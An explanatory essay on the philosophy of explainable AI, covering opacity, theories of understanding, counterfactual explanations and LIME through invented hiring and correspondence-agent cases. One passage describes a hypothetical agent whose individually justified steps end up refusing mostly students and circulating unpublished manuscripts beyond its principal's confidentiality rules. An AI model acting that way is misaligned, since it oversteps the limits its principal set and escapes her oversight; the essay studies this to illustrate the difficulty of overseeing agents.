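# Human understanding of AI behaviour: what it requires, and what it does for accountability and human agency

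## AI systems, their behaviour, and what makes them opaque

Philosophy, computer science, psychology and law all study human understanding of AI behaviour. An AI system is software that turns information into a prediction, a ranking, a text or an action. Its behaviour is what it does, whether that is a single output, its general pattern of outputs, or a sequence of actions over time. AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a prison sentence. For many of these systems, nobody, including the engineers who built them, can fully explain why they produced a given output. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow why it behaves as it does.

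Opaque AI systems are harder to check for accuracy and fairness and harder to repair, and their decisions are harder for the people affected to contest, as the philosopher Will Fleisher notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, and it is not obvious how anyone could oversee a system they do not understand at all. But people rely every day on medicines and machines whose workings they could not explain, and some philosophers think a good test record is all anyone should ask of AI too. Much of the disagreement depends on who has to understand what, and for which purpose. Two invented cases help separate these questions.

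April applies for a job at a company that uses an AI system to rank applicants using their résumés and cognitive ability test results. A hiring manager looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. April ranks tenth, and the manager rejects her. A human made the decision, but he relied on a ranking that he may not be able to explain.

The other case involves an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many steps and using tools, with little supervision of each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "Secretary Agent" that manages the professional correspondence of a research group's leader. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on to her whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, so if she had to approve each one, there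 would be little point in delegating the work.

### Training against programming

A developer who programs a hiring system writes its rules, such as adding ten points for a relevant degree and subtracting five for each missing certificate. To find out why an applicant named April came tenth, someone can read the rules and add up the points.

A neural network is made of simple units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and sends a signal onward if the sum passes a threshold. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6 and −0.4, the sum is 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28, so the unit sends a signal if its threshold is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3. The units are arranged in layers. An input layer receives the data (such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in an application), an output layer delivers the result, and hidden layers lie between them. A "deep"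 network has at least two hidden layers. One unit is easy to follow, but some networks already had hundreds of billions of connections when Fleisher wrote.

Developers set these weights by training the network on examples with known answers. For a hiring system, the examples might be past applications and the company's decision on each. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, and after enough corrections the outputs mostly match the answers, even if the company's past decisions were bad. The developers choose the examples, the arrangement of the units and the training algorithm, but they do not write the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces.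 A developer can fully understand the first without understanding the second.

An AI system can be opaque even to developers who can print every one of its weights. Suppose a printout gives the value 0.42 at neuron 456. Demichelis (2024) observes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that this number means nothing to a reader, because earlier calculations have already mixed the original inputs together many times. The neuron's place in the list carries no meaning either. Shuffling the ten units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function the network computes exactly the same, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 such orderings. Creel grants that someone with the input and all the weights could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. That person still would not know why the network classifies the image correctly or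 how much each neuron contributed. The full record of the arithmetic would not give them a shorter account of which facts about the image mattered.

### One output, a pattern, a course of action

People who ask why an AI system did something may want to know different things. April wants to know why the system gave her the rank it did. An auditor wants to know how the system ranks people in general, including which entries count most and whether equally qualified men and women fare alike. Computer scientists call April's question local and the auditor's global, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other. April might learn that she missed out on an interview because she lacked a certificate, without learning anything about how the system treats applicants who have it.

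Agents add a third object, the course of action. Baum and colleagues describe a week in which the Secretary Agent declines several meetings. Each refusal has a decent justification, such as a slot already taken, a marginal topic or a sender the agent does not recognise. But the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to write at short notice and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. The research leader cares a good deal about mentoring and would reject this outcome if she saw it, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal. The agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts, each time to a colleague who asked for one and had some reason to see it. After half a dozen forwards, the manuscripts are circulating more widely than her confidentiality rules allow.

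A course of action differs from a general pattern in more than the number of cases, because an agent's steps build on one another and a batch of rankings need not. The agent accepts a journalist for Tuesday afternoon, then refuses a student because the slot is full. To understand the week, one has to know the order of events and their combined effect, and a description of how the agent responds to a typical message includes neither. The distinction is not sharp, since a hiring system can also produce a biased pattern from rejections that each look defensible.

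The people who ask for explanations also differ in what they need. Developers need to find and repair faults. Those who deploy or oversee a system, like the hiring manager and the research leader, need to know when to trust it and when to step in. The people affected by its outputs want to know why they got their result, whether it was fair and what they could do about it. Fleisher regards them as the most important group. It also includes the students in the second case, who may not even know that an agent turned them down. Outside investigators ask for explanations too, as does the public, which has to decide which uses of AI to allow. An explanation that serves a developer may be useless to April, and vice versa.

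### Kinds of opacity

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI use "opaque" sometimes to describe a property of the system and sometimes to describe the situation of the people who deal with it. The second usage is safer because speakers must then say who cannot follow what.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, a division that Fleisher adopts. The first is secrecy. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, as with Facebook's news feed or COMPAS, a system that American courts use in sentencing. If the vendor of the hiring system does the same, neither April nor the manager can look inside, whatever their skills. The second is lack of expertise. Even if the vendor publishes everything, April cannot read the files. The third is complexity. In this case, the vendor's own engineers have the code, the weights and the training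 data and still cannot explain why April came tenth rather than third. A system can be opaque for all three reasons at once, and a law that compels disclosure addresses only secrecy. A plain-language summary would help April, but only if somebody understands the system well enough to write one.

Philosophers of science discussed opacity before deep learning became dominant, in connection with computer simulations of such things as the climate. Beisbart (2021) sums up the rough idea as that the workings of these simulations are difficult to access. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the standard definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to what she may conclude from it. By this test, opacity is very common, and even a pocket calculator is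 opaque to most of its users. A process is essentially opaque, in a stronger sense, if she *could not* know all those elements, given the kind of being she is. A ten-line scoring rule may be opaque to someone only until she studies it, whereas a network with billions of weights is plausibly opaque to every human being permanently. Other kinds of model can be opaque too. A decision tree, which is a series of nested yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow with five questions but practically impossible to follow with a million.

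Creel objects to one part of Humphreys's account, his description of opaque models as "too fast for humans to follow in detail". She replies that even trivial calculations on a modern computer are too fast to watch, and that people can read the logs afterwards. The obstacle is size, because checking every step could take longer than a lifetime, and someone who had checked them all might still not see how they combine to produce the result. This seems right for April, who asks her question after the event and can wait for a careful answer, but it is less clearly right for oversight. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases Humphreys's opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide, and treats it as a practical trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of surveying the process. The Secretary Agent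 fits that description well. Each of its actions may be easy to follow, and the research leader could study the whole week given enough time, but by then the students would already have received their refusals. The same post adds that human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense, and sometimes to themselves. A hiring manager who rejects people on a hunch is one example.

Fleisher also discusses what Emily Sullivan calls *link uncertainty*, which is not knowing how the parts of a model connect to the features of the world that the model tracks. In a well-known example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, since the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It classified similar photographs well, but anyone who assumed that it relied on the animal's shape was wrong. Similarly, part of the hiring network may respond strongly to April's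 application, and the engineers may not know whether that part tracks her experience, a gap in her employment or her writing style. In Fleisher's view, even establishing the link would not make everything clear, because the feature could be a complex combination that matches no human category.

Creel herself sets secrecy and lack of expertise aside and divides up the opacity that troubles even skilled people. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

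- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. For the hiring system, that means knowing the rule by which applications become ranks.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm: which parts of the program do what, and how they work together to produce the ranking.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data, such as the day it processed April's file.

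Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, and her examples support this. Programmers write climate models, but over the years they add so many local patches for practical rather than theoretical reasons that it becomes hard to say which algorithm the whole model carries out. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. They knew what the programs were meant to compute, but not how the code was computing it. With a deep network, by contrast, one can trace the numbers through every layer and still not know what algorithm the network has learned.

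Run transparency is the easiest to forget. Suppose April's file was damaged on upload and the system received it without her degree. The rule may be sensible and the code correct, so studying them won't reveal why she came tenth. Creel also includes some cases of bias in this category. Systems that score defendants for the risk of reoffending often use the number of past arrests, and where the police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the scores are skewed against that group. An auditor who examines only the algorithm and the code will miss this bias; she has to know how the data were collected and what the software does with them.

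### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

The terms for remedies to opacity are used less consistently than the terms for opacity itself. Fleisher finds at least three uses of "transparency" in the literature: the opposite of opacity, the quality of models simple enough to understand directly, and the publication of code and development records. Researchers usually apply "interpretability" to models of the kind people could write by hand, such as small decision trees, but they often judge it by intuition rather than by a definition. "Explainability" sometimes means the same as interpretability, but more often refers to *post hoc* methods, which leave the opaque system unchanged and build a second, simpler model to explain what it did. So a company could publish its code and call the hiring system transparent, and a critic who uses the word differently could disagree, without either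 being wrong about the system.

Demichelis would reserve "explainability" for the unambiguous access that mathematics gives. He concludes that, since nobody has such access to a deep network, people should speak of interpretability instead and stop hoping for complete explanations. His warning against false promises is fair, but his definition is very strict. By that standard, a doctor who tells a patient that smoking damaged his lungs has not explained anything, because the account is partial.

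Fleisher proposes defining all three words in terms of understanding. A model is interpretable, or transparent, *for a given person* if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable to a person if it comes with a method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the system made the decision it did. On these definitions, the hiring system might be interpretable for its developer but not for April, and still be explainable to her. Publishing the code no longer makes a system transparent to people who cannot read it. One drawback is that "interpretable" and "transparent" now mean the same thing. Another is that their shared definition depends heavily on what counts as "a sufficient degree". Fleisher says that understanding comes in degrees and that people differ in what they already know, so no single threshold will fit April, the manager and the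 engineers.

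## What it is to understand something

Fleisher defines both "interpretable" and "explainable" in terms of understanding, and philosophers disagree about what understanding is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), modern theorists of knowledge largely neglected the topic until the end of the twentieth century, and philosophers of science often distrusted it because they took understanding to be a mere feeling. The recent literature distinguishes three kinds of understanding.

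*Understanding why* is about a particular fact, such as why April came tenth. *Understanding a system*, which philosophers call objectual understanding, is about a whole whose parts depend on one another, such as the New York subway or the hiring system. *Practical understanding* is shown in skilled activity, like playing the guitar well. Someone who works with the Secretary Agent every day may learn to word instructions so that it does what she wants, without being able to say why one wording works better than another. Stuart observes in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that philosophers writing about AI in science have mostly discussed understanding why and paid little attention to practical understanding.

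### Knowing the cause

On an account that goes back to Aristotle, understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a person who moves from knowing that something happened to understanding why gains more knowledge, not "some sort of superknowledge". The account is usually read as saying that someone understands why *p* if she knows that *p* because of *q*. April would then understand her rank as soon as she knew that she came tenth because she lacked a certificate.

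In a well-known counterexample from Duncan Pritchard, a house burns down and a young child asks the fire chief why. The chief, who is a reliable source, says that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the child believes him. The child now seems to know the cause. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard finds it implausible that he understands why the house burned down. April could be in the same position. Suppose the vendor tells her, truthfully, that she came tenth because of the typeface of her résumé. She knows what a typeface is and now knows the cause, but she can't see how a typeface could matter.

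Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, replies that there are two ways of knowing a cause. A person can merely accept the statement that one thing caused another, or she can grasp how the two are related and see that a change in one would have changed the other. A child who sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound has some understanding of the fire, and the chief has more. Similarly, a cook may know that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions, while a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can add that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. Grimm argues that if only the chemist understood, it would be hard to explain why understanding requires chemistry but not physics, and most everyday understanding would no longer count as understanding.

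This account handles April's case fairly well. If she sees that another typeface would have given her a better rank, she understands a little. An engineer who knows that the software garbles her typeface when it reads the file understands more, because he can say which other typefaces would cause trouble. The drawback is that the account sets a low bar for understanding, so saying that April "understands" her rank tells us little unless we also know how many questions of this kind she can answer.

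"Cause" may also be the wrong word for what goes on inside a network. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that talk of causes there is only an analogy, because the units pass numbers to each other and the real causal processes take place in the hardware. Grimm's account can accommodate this objection. He is willing to replace "causes" with "dependencies", which include the way a whole depends on its parts, and April's rank certainly depends on the information the system received about her.

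### Grasping as a set of abilities

People often say that someone who understands "grasps" a connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* says that writers who use the term "grasp" rarely explain it. Alison Hills explains grasping as a set of abilities. In one of her examples, a person learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. She may know this and still have nothing to say when asked about fish or animals raised in better conditions. In that case, according to Hills, she does not understand why eating meat is wrong.

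Hills lists six abilities. Suppose that April came tenth because she lacked a certificate. Someone who understands why she came tenth can:

1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude from the missing certificate that April would (probably) rank low;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion about a similar case, such as an applicant who lacks a different certificate;
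5. name the missing certificate as the reason when told only of April's rank;
6. name the right reason for a similar applicant's rank.

Hills treats all six abilities as necessary, though people can have each to a greater or lesser degree, and she allows that some cases may require others. With an opaque system, the abilities that concern similar cases are the hard ones. The manager may explain April's rank fluently but then get the next applicant's rank wrong, because the network gives a missing certificate less weight when the person has twenty years' experience.

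Christoph Kelp objects by imagining a being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but is entirely passive, drawing no inferences and making no predictions. Kelp thinks this being surely understands everything. But a being may have an ability it never uses. For the objection to work, the being must be one that *could not* draw an inference if it tried, and then it is much less obvious that it understands. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object more modestly that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to notice if it turns green. They may well be right that understanding is psychologically nothing special, but that is no reason to drop Hills's list as a description of what someone who understands can do.

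The ability view also extends to whole systems. In later work, Grimm compares understanding a system to having a map of variables joined by arrows, where a person can change one value and trace the effects on the others. Someone who understood the Secretary Agent's week this way could see that accepting the journalist led the agent to refuse the student, and that a rule reserving two hours for students would have prevented the refusal.

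### Success in using what one knows

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt describes a student who correctly answers that increasing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere causes global warming. To understand why it has this effect, he says, she also needs a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect, and the skill to use it.

Páez applies this to machine learning. He thinks the word "explanation" has become so confused in AI research that people should stop trying to define it and instead ask whether a person understands the system. She does if she can identify its parts and how they depend on one another well enough to use that knowledge. Uses include saying what the output would have been for a different input, and repairing, improving, profiting from or gaming the system. There is no single standard of success. De Regt points out that seventeenth-century scientists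 found only pushes between touching bodies intelligible, but their successors, impressed by Newton's theory of gravitation, accepted action at a distance. Páez thinks the standard for understanding an AI system likewise depends on who uses it and for what purpose, and that observers can check whether a given person meets it.

But success alone can't be enough for understanding. Suppose April reads on a forum that applicants should include the phrase "results-driven", adds it, and comes second. She has succeeded without understanding anything about the system. Páez can say that her success did not come from knowing how the parts of the system depend on one another. He can also ask what she would do once the phrase stopped working. These additions bring his account close to Hills's.

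Stuart deals with such cases by requiring skills rather than mere abilities. Good eyesight is an ability, but sharper eyes do not give a person more understanding. A radiologist's trained eye for tumours on an X-ray is a skill, because she learned it with effort, it serves a particular task, and she controls how she uses it. Another philosopher, John Bengson, holds that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method, typically expressed in skilled action. Stuart replies that skill often comes first, and cites a four-year study of ecologists who developed skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit. So on Stuart's view, a person who has learned by long trial and error how to instruct the Secretary Agent has practical understanding, even if she cannot state her method. This understanding is not the same as knowing why the agent responds as it does, and a new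 version of the agent could suddenly make her skill useless.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Nobody can know something false, so philosophers call knowledge *factive*. They dispute whether understanding is factive too, mainly when it is understanding of a system or a subject. Nearly all of them think that understanding why something is so is factive. For example, someone who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused does not understand why the house burned down.

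The standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, in which the pressure of a gas times its volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times its temperature. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. The law is based on a model in which molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet physicists use the law to understand real gases. Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding need not be factive, and that even its central claims can be false. Copernicus thought that the Earth moves round the sun in a circle, but his theory was still a great advance in understanding over the one it replaced, and Kepler's ellipses were a further advance.

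Critics have several replies. Pritchard points out that a competent physicist does not believe that the ideal gas exists. She accepts the law as a useful fiction, so she need not have any false beliefs, and a physicist who took it literally would understand gases less well. Elgin grants the point about belief. Michael Strevens thinks an idealisation conveys a truth about which factors make no difference. The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero because they hardly affect the behaviour in question. Jonathan Kvanvig's compromise is that a person can understand a subject despite having false beliefs at its edges, but not at its centre. This fits how people talk about experts, who all have some false beliefs, but he needs to say what makes a belief central. It also seems harsh to say that a person does not understand a large subject because of one false central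 belief when she is right about everything else.

Dropping the truth requirement altogether looks worse. A conspiracy theorist can have a detailed and coherent picture of events without understanding them, and people who discover they were wrong about a subject say they only thought they understood it.

Strevens's idea works well for AI systems. Suppose the hiring manager believes that each year of experience adds two points to an applicant's score. This is strictly false, because the effect depends on the other entries. But if it is nearly right for the applicants he sees, and he knows it is an approximation, he understands the system somewhat as a physicist understands a gas. Another person might think that the wolf classifier in the last section looks at the animal's shape. Her account is just as simple, and she often predicts correctly with it, but it leaves out the snow, which makes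 the difference to the classifier's output. Explanation tools that simplify the systems they describe can also be tested by whether they keep what makes the difference.

Páez rejects factivity for another reason. Understanding involves claims about what would have happened if things had been different, many of which nobody can verify. This is not a strong argument, because a claim can be true even if nobody has verified it. It is even weaker for AI systems, since the vendor can often rerun April's application with the certificate added and see what happens.

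Truth may not be enough either, if a person came by it through luck. Pritchard imagines someone who asks a man dressed as a fire officer why a house burned down. The man isn't an officer, but he happens to give the right answer. Pritchard thinks the questioner still doesn't understand why the house burned down, though she would if she had asked the one real officer in a crowd of impostors. Kvanvig is more lenient and cares mainly about how well a person's true beliefs fit together. If April's explanation came from software that picks a reason at random and happened to pick the right one, Pritchard's verdict seems better, because nothing connects her explanation to the system it is about.

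### Prediction and the feeling of understanding

Someone can predict what a system will do without understanding why. A recruitment consultant who has sent many people to April's prospective employer may predict fairly accurately who will rank high because he has noticed which of his clients did well, even though he has no idea which entries the system uses. His predictions may fail as soon as the company retrains the system or someone with an unusual career applies. Understanding without prediction is possible too. An engineer may understand exactly why the Secretary Agent refused a student on Tuesday but be unable to say what it will do next week, because that depends on who writes to it.

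The feeling of understanding is an even poorer guide. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of explanation, warned that a bad explanation can satisfy a questioner completely. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter stays up, or how pedals move a bicycle, but are badly wrong. To illustrate understanding without the feeling, Finnur Dellsén imagines Alice, a pupil who has failed at everything all year and then derives Pythagoras's theorem without help. The proof seems to her no different from her earlier failures, but Dellsén says that she understands the theorem. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, is not convinced, since Alice may not believe that her proof succeeded. Whether or not Alice understands the theorem, April's sense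 that everything is now clear does not show that she understands her rank.

### Six abilities and four people

Some researchers in explainable AI now ask what a person who understands a system can do, instead of looking for a complete definition of understanding. They sort these abilities into six clusters, drawing on philosophy, psychology and education research.

| Ability | What it is | In April's case |
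|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees a 10 beside April's name and knows that it is her rank |
| Assessing | Judging correctly whether an output, or another aspect of the system, is adequate | April can tell whether her sex improperly lowered her rank |
| Predicting | Estimating what the system will do with a given input | The consultant foresees that April will rank high at a certain company |
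| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to reach a goal | April earns the certificate and adds it to her next application |
| Explaining | Saying what led to an output, or how the parts produce it | The manager tells April which entries counted against her |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and how they work together to meet set requirements | A developer builds a fair and accurate ranking system and can say what each part does |

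The later abilities in the table tend to be more demanding, but a person can have a later one without having all the earlier ones. An engineer might be able to explain in detail how the missing certificate lowered April's rank but be unable to assess whether that was appropriate, because he doesn't know whether the job requires one. Intervening and explaining are about equally demanding, but some people can fix problems that they cannot explain. Training a deep network does not count as designing it, because the developer never specifies how the finished network works.

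April needs different abilities at different times. Before she applies, it helps to be able to predict how she will rank. After the rejection, she needs to assess whether the system treated her unfairly, and if she wants to try again, she needs to know what to change. The hiring manager can follow the ranking if he recognises what it means, but to answer for his decision, he must also be able to assess the ranking and explain it to April. An auditor has to assess whether the results are fair overall and predict whether they will be fair for future applicants. A developer who finds that the results are unfair must intervene in the system. If the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is right that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand directly, the developer may even need to be able to design such a model.

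The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against defining interpretability by what people can do with a system, because such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what it consists in. The same objection applies to understanding. An engineer who loses the ability to speak can no longer explain the hiring system, and one who loses access to the computer can no longer intervene in it, but both still understand it. People can also seem to have these abilities without understanding the system, as when they guess correctly or recite a memorised explanation.

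Defenders of the six clusters answer that guessing does not count as predicting, or repeating as explaining, and that a good test would expose both by asking people to put an explanation in other words or make predictions about altered cases. To the main objection, they reply that they never meant to say what understanding ultimately is, and want only a notion precise enough to state what a given person needs. For that purpose, they say, the abilities matter in themselves. For example, a manager who understands April's rank perfectly but cannot explain it to her does not help her.

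If the abilities are only effects of understanding, as this reply concedes, tests of them provide evidence of it in the way a thermometer provides evidence of an infection, and the evidence can mislead. Some philosophers would not concede that the abilities are only effects. Stuart notes that Strevens takes grasping itself to be a kind of ability, in which case Krishnan's contrast between the inner state and the ability largely disappears. The engineer without speech can still work out what the system would do with a different application, and a defender of the ability view could say that her understanding consists in this mental ability. She would then need speech and access to a computer only to display it.

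### Three hard cases

A woman might be able to predict every output of the hiring system without knowing what caused any of them. If she has only seen a leaked list of the results, she understands nothing. But the right rank might simply come to her for any application anyone could write, much as a chicken-sexer can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. She could then work out which entries April's rank depended on by imagining April's file with one entry changed at a time and noting her own predictions. On Grimm's broad notion of a cause, she would then no longer be ignorant of the causes. Until she did this, she would have the means to understand why April came tenth but would not yet understand it. In either case, she would not know how the system works inside, and might have no idea how a change to its code would affect the ranks.

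*The man who has memorised all the weights.* Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that a full list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the output, because the output follows from them. They add that complexity may make an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being one. Páez replies, much as Demichelis would, that nobody could interpret the weights in terms of the original inputs. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would perform equally well. This second argument seems mistaken, because even if the training data may not single out one setting, the developers can still read off the one their network has. His point about interpretation still holds. Kelp measures understanding by how *well connected* a person's knowledge is. By that measure, the man who has memorised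 the weights falls short because he knows billions of separate facts but hardly any of the links between them. If he could also do the arithmetic in his head, he could predict every output perfectly but would still have to work out those links.

An engineer tells the manager why April came tenth, and he passes the explanation on word for word. Being told something can sometimes be enough to understand it, though Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from one person to another in the way that knowledge does. Hills's reason is that people can't hand over a skill by talking. But if someone arrives late and says "traffic", the person who was waiting understands at once. Grimm's explanation is that the listener already knows how traffic delays people. The engineer's sentence can do the same for a manager who knows roughly how the system scores applications. A manager who lacks that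 background can only repeat the words, and Grimm doubts that such a person even believes what he is saying. April can test whether the manager understands by asking him if a different certificate would have helped.

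## Explaining an AI system's output by its causes

An engineer who tells the hiring manager why April came tenth normally names a cause. Philosophers of science have worked out what such an explanation should contain, and most methods for explaining AI systems supply some part of it. A rule with invented numbers makes the parts easier to see. Suppose the hiring system scores applicants as follows and recommends an interview at 3.0 or above:

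score = 0.4 × years of experience + 1.0 × certificate − 0.5 × career gaps

The certificate counts as 1 for applicants who have it and 0 for the rest. April has six years' experience, no certificate and one career gap, so she scores 2.4 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.9. A real network's rule would be far too complicated to write on one line.

### Interventions, contrasts and mechanisms

James Woodward's theory of causation, which Fleisher adopts, treats every causal claim as a claim about a possible experiment. One thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second in a range of circumstances. An intervention changes the first without affecting the second in any other way. Adding the certificate to April's file and changing nothing else would raise her score from 1.9 to 2.9, so the missing certificate is a cause of her low score. If she had left work for a year to earn it, she would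 also have a second career gap, and her score would be only 2.4. The rise from 1.9 to 2.4 understates the certificate's effect because the second gap lowers her score.

The test also separates causes from things that merely correlate with them. The recruitment consultant may notice that rowers tend to get interviews, but adding rowing to April's file leaves her score at 1.9.

The words "in a range of circumstances" matter because a certificate would change the outcome for only some applicants. It would get an interview for anyone who scores at least 2.0 but less than 3.0 without it. April would still have fallen just short, at 2.9. So "you were turned down because you lacked a certificate" fully explains the result for those applicants but only partly explains April's.

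People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, often unstated. Lipton argued that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between the two cases. Suppose Ben has six years' experience, the certificate and no gap, and scores 3.4. April scored lower than Ben because she has no certificate and one gap; her experience is irrelevant because his is the same. Carla has nine years' experience, no certificate and one gap, and scores 3.1. April scored lower than Carla only because she has less experience. The explanation changes even though the facts about April are the same. Similarly, the Secretary Agent refused the student rather than the journalist on Tuesday because the journalist had written earlier, but explaining why it refused more students than collaborators over the week requires a different comparison.

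Explanation by mechanism goes further by describing the parts of a thing, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the result. Philosophers took this idea mainly from biology, where researchers explain a heartbeat by describing valves, muscle and electrical signals. An experiment on April's file can show that the certificate matters to a network without showing how. There is hardly any difference between showing that and showing how for the invented rule, because its mechanism is three multiplications and a sum.

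Hempel had a different model, in which an explanation deduces the event from general laws and particular facts. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher apply this model when they say that a network's weights explain its output, with the weights in place of the laws. Páez objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a trained network is a custom-made device and a description of it is only a long list of particular facts. This objection seems right about Hempel, but it does not count against Woodward's account, which requires only that changing the input would change the output in a stable way. Some systems can give different outputs for the same input, and for these systems one has to ask how an intervention changes the probability of an output.

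### The nearest application that would have succeeded

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to differ. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in 2017. To produce one for April, someone with access to the system would:

1. state the output she wanted, here a score of at least 3.0;
2. choose a way to measure how far apart two applications are;
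3. change the entries in her application, singly and together, and have the system score each version;
4. report the nearest version that reaches 3.0.

April is 1.1 points short of the 3.0 threshold. If only her experience changed, she would need another 1.1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.75 years, or 8.75 in total, which gives 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. She would also reach the threshold with a certificate and no career gap (2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4), or with a certificate and three more months of work (2.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 3.0).

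All three statements are true, and which one is "nearest" depends on step 2. If distance is the number of entries changed, extra experience is nearest because it changes only one. If a year, a certificate and a gap each count as one unit, the distances are 2.75, 2 and 1.25, so the certificate with three more months is nearest. Nothing in the hiring system determines which measure is right.

April's purpose can determine which explanation she needs. If she wants to reapply, she can get the certificate and work three more months, but she cannot erase a gap in her past. If she took that time off to look after a baby and suspects that the system is unfair to mothers, she needs to know that the gap lowered her score by half a point. The statement "you would have needed 8.75 years" does not mention this, and the search would never return the gap by itself, because removing it only raises her score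 to 2.4. A vendor who wanted to avoid awkward questions could give her only the statement about experience without lying. Even if she learned about the half point, she would need an audit of many applications to know whether the system penalises women more often than men.

This method needs no access to the system's internals, and it involves no approximation because the original system scored every version. But its answers hold only for the system as it was when queried. If the company retrains it while April studies for her certificate, she may no longer be able to reach 3.0.

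### A simple model near one case

*Feature attribution* divides up the credit for an output among the entries in the input. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published one of the best-known methods, LIME, in 2016. Fleisher uses it as his main example. For April it would go roughly like this:

1. Make many altered copies of her application, with more or less experience, with and without the certificate, and so on.
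2. Have the original system score each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to these scores, giving most attention to the copies closest to her real application.
4. Present the weights, often as a bar chart, as the importance of each entry.

If the hiring system used the invented rule, LIME would recover 0.4, 1.0 and −0.5, because the rule is a weighted sum. If the system used a network instead, LIME would find a weighted sum that roughly matches the network's behaviour *near April*, much as a short straight line can match a small stretch of a curve. If no simple model fits well enough, LIME warns the user.

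LIME alters copies of a photograph by greying out patches. When Google's Inception network gave a picture a 0.21 probability of containing a Labrador, LIME returned the picture with everything grey except the regions that had counted most towards that label. LIME also revealed that the wolf classifier relied on snow.

Entries that LIME marks as unimportant may still affect the output if they change a lot. Fleisher thinks LIME's focus on small changes is often an advantage, because applicants can usually make only small changes. A loan applicant gains more from learning the effect of a modest rise in income than the effect of a complete change in her debts. An auditor who wants to know how the system treats everyone needs a different tool, such as a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the original over its whole range.

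### The rationalisation objection

LIME and surrogates explain one model by means of another, and some critics think this disqualifies them. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the reasons such tools supply may not be the actual reasons for the output, and that people come away with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and states it as an argument:

1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
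2. The explaining model sometimes disagrees with the original about an output.
3. An explaining model with both of these faults probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
4. So explaining models do not give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. Indeed, as Rudin has pointed out, an explanation that always agreed with the original could replace it. But Fleisher rejects the third premise because, he argues, it would condemn much of science.

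One of his examples is the vampire bat, which feeds hungry neighbours blood from its own hunt. Biologists use a model of repeated exchanges between two animals to explain how this habit could evolve. In the model, each animal benefits from helping because the other will help in turn. The model also assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Both assumptions are false for real bats, but they remove complications and make the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

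Fleisher finds the same advantages in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough for people to follow. A weight of zero indicates that an entry makes no real difference, much as the ideal gas law treats the forces between molecules. LIME also picks out the patterns that matter to an applicant from the vast number in a network. He admits that a model can also be simple because it is mistaken, so these features are advantages only if LIME's model also predicts well.

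In principle, then, an explaining model can be false and still help someone understand the original.

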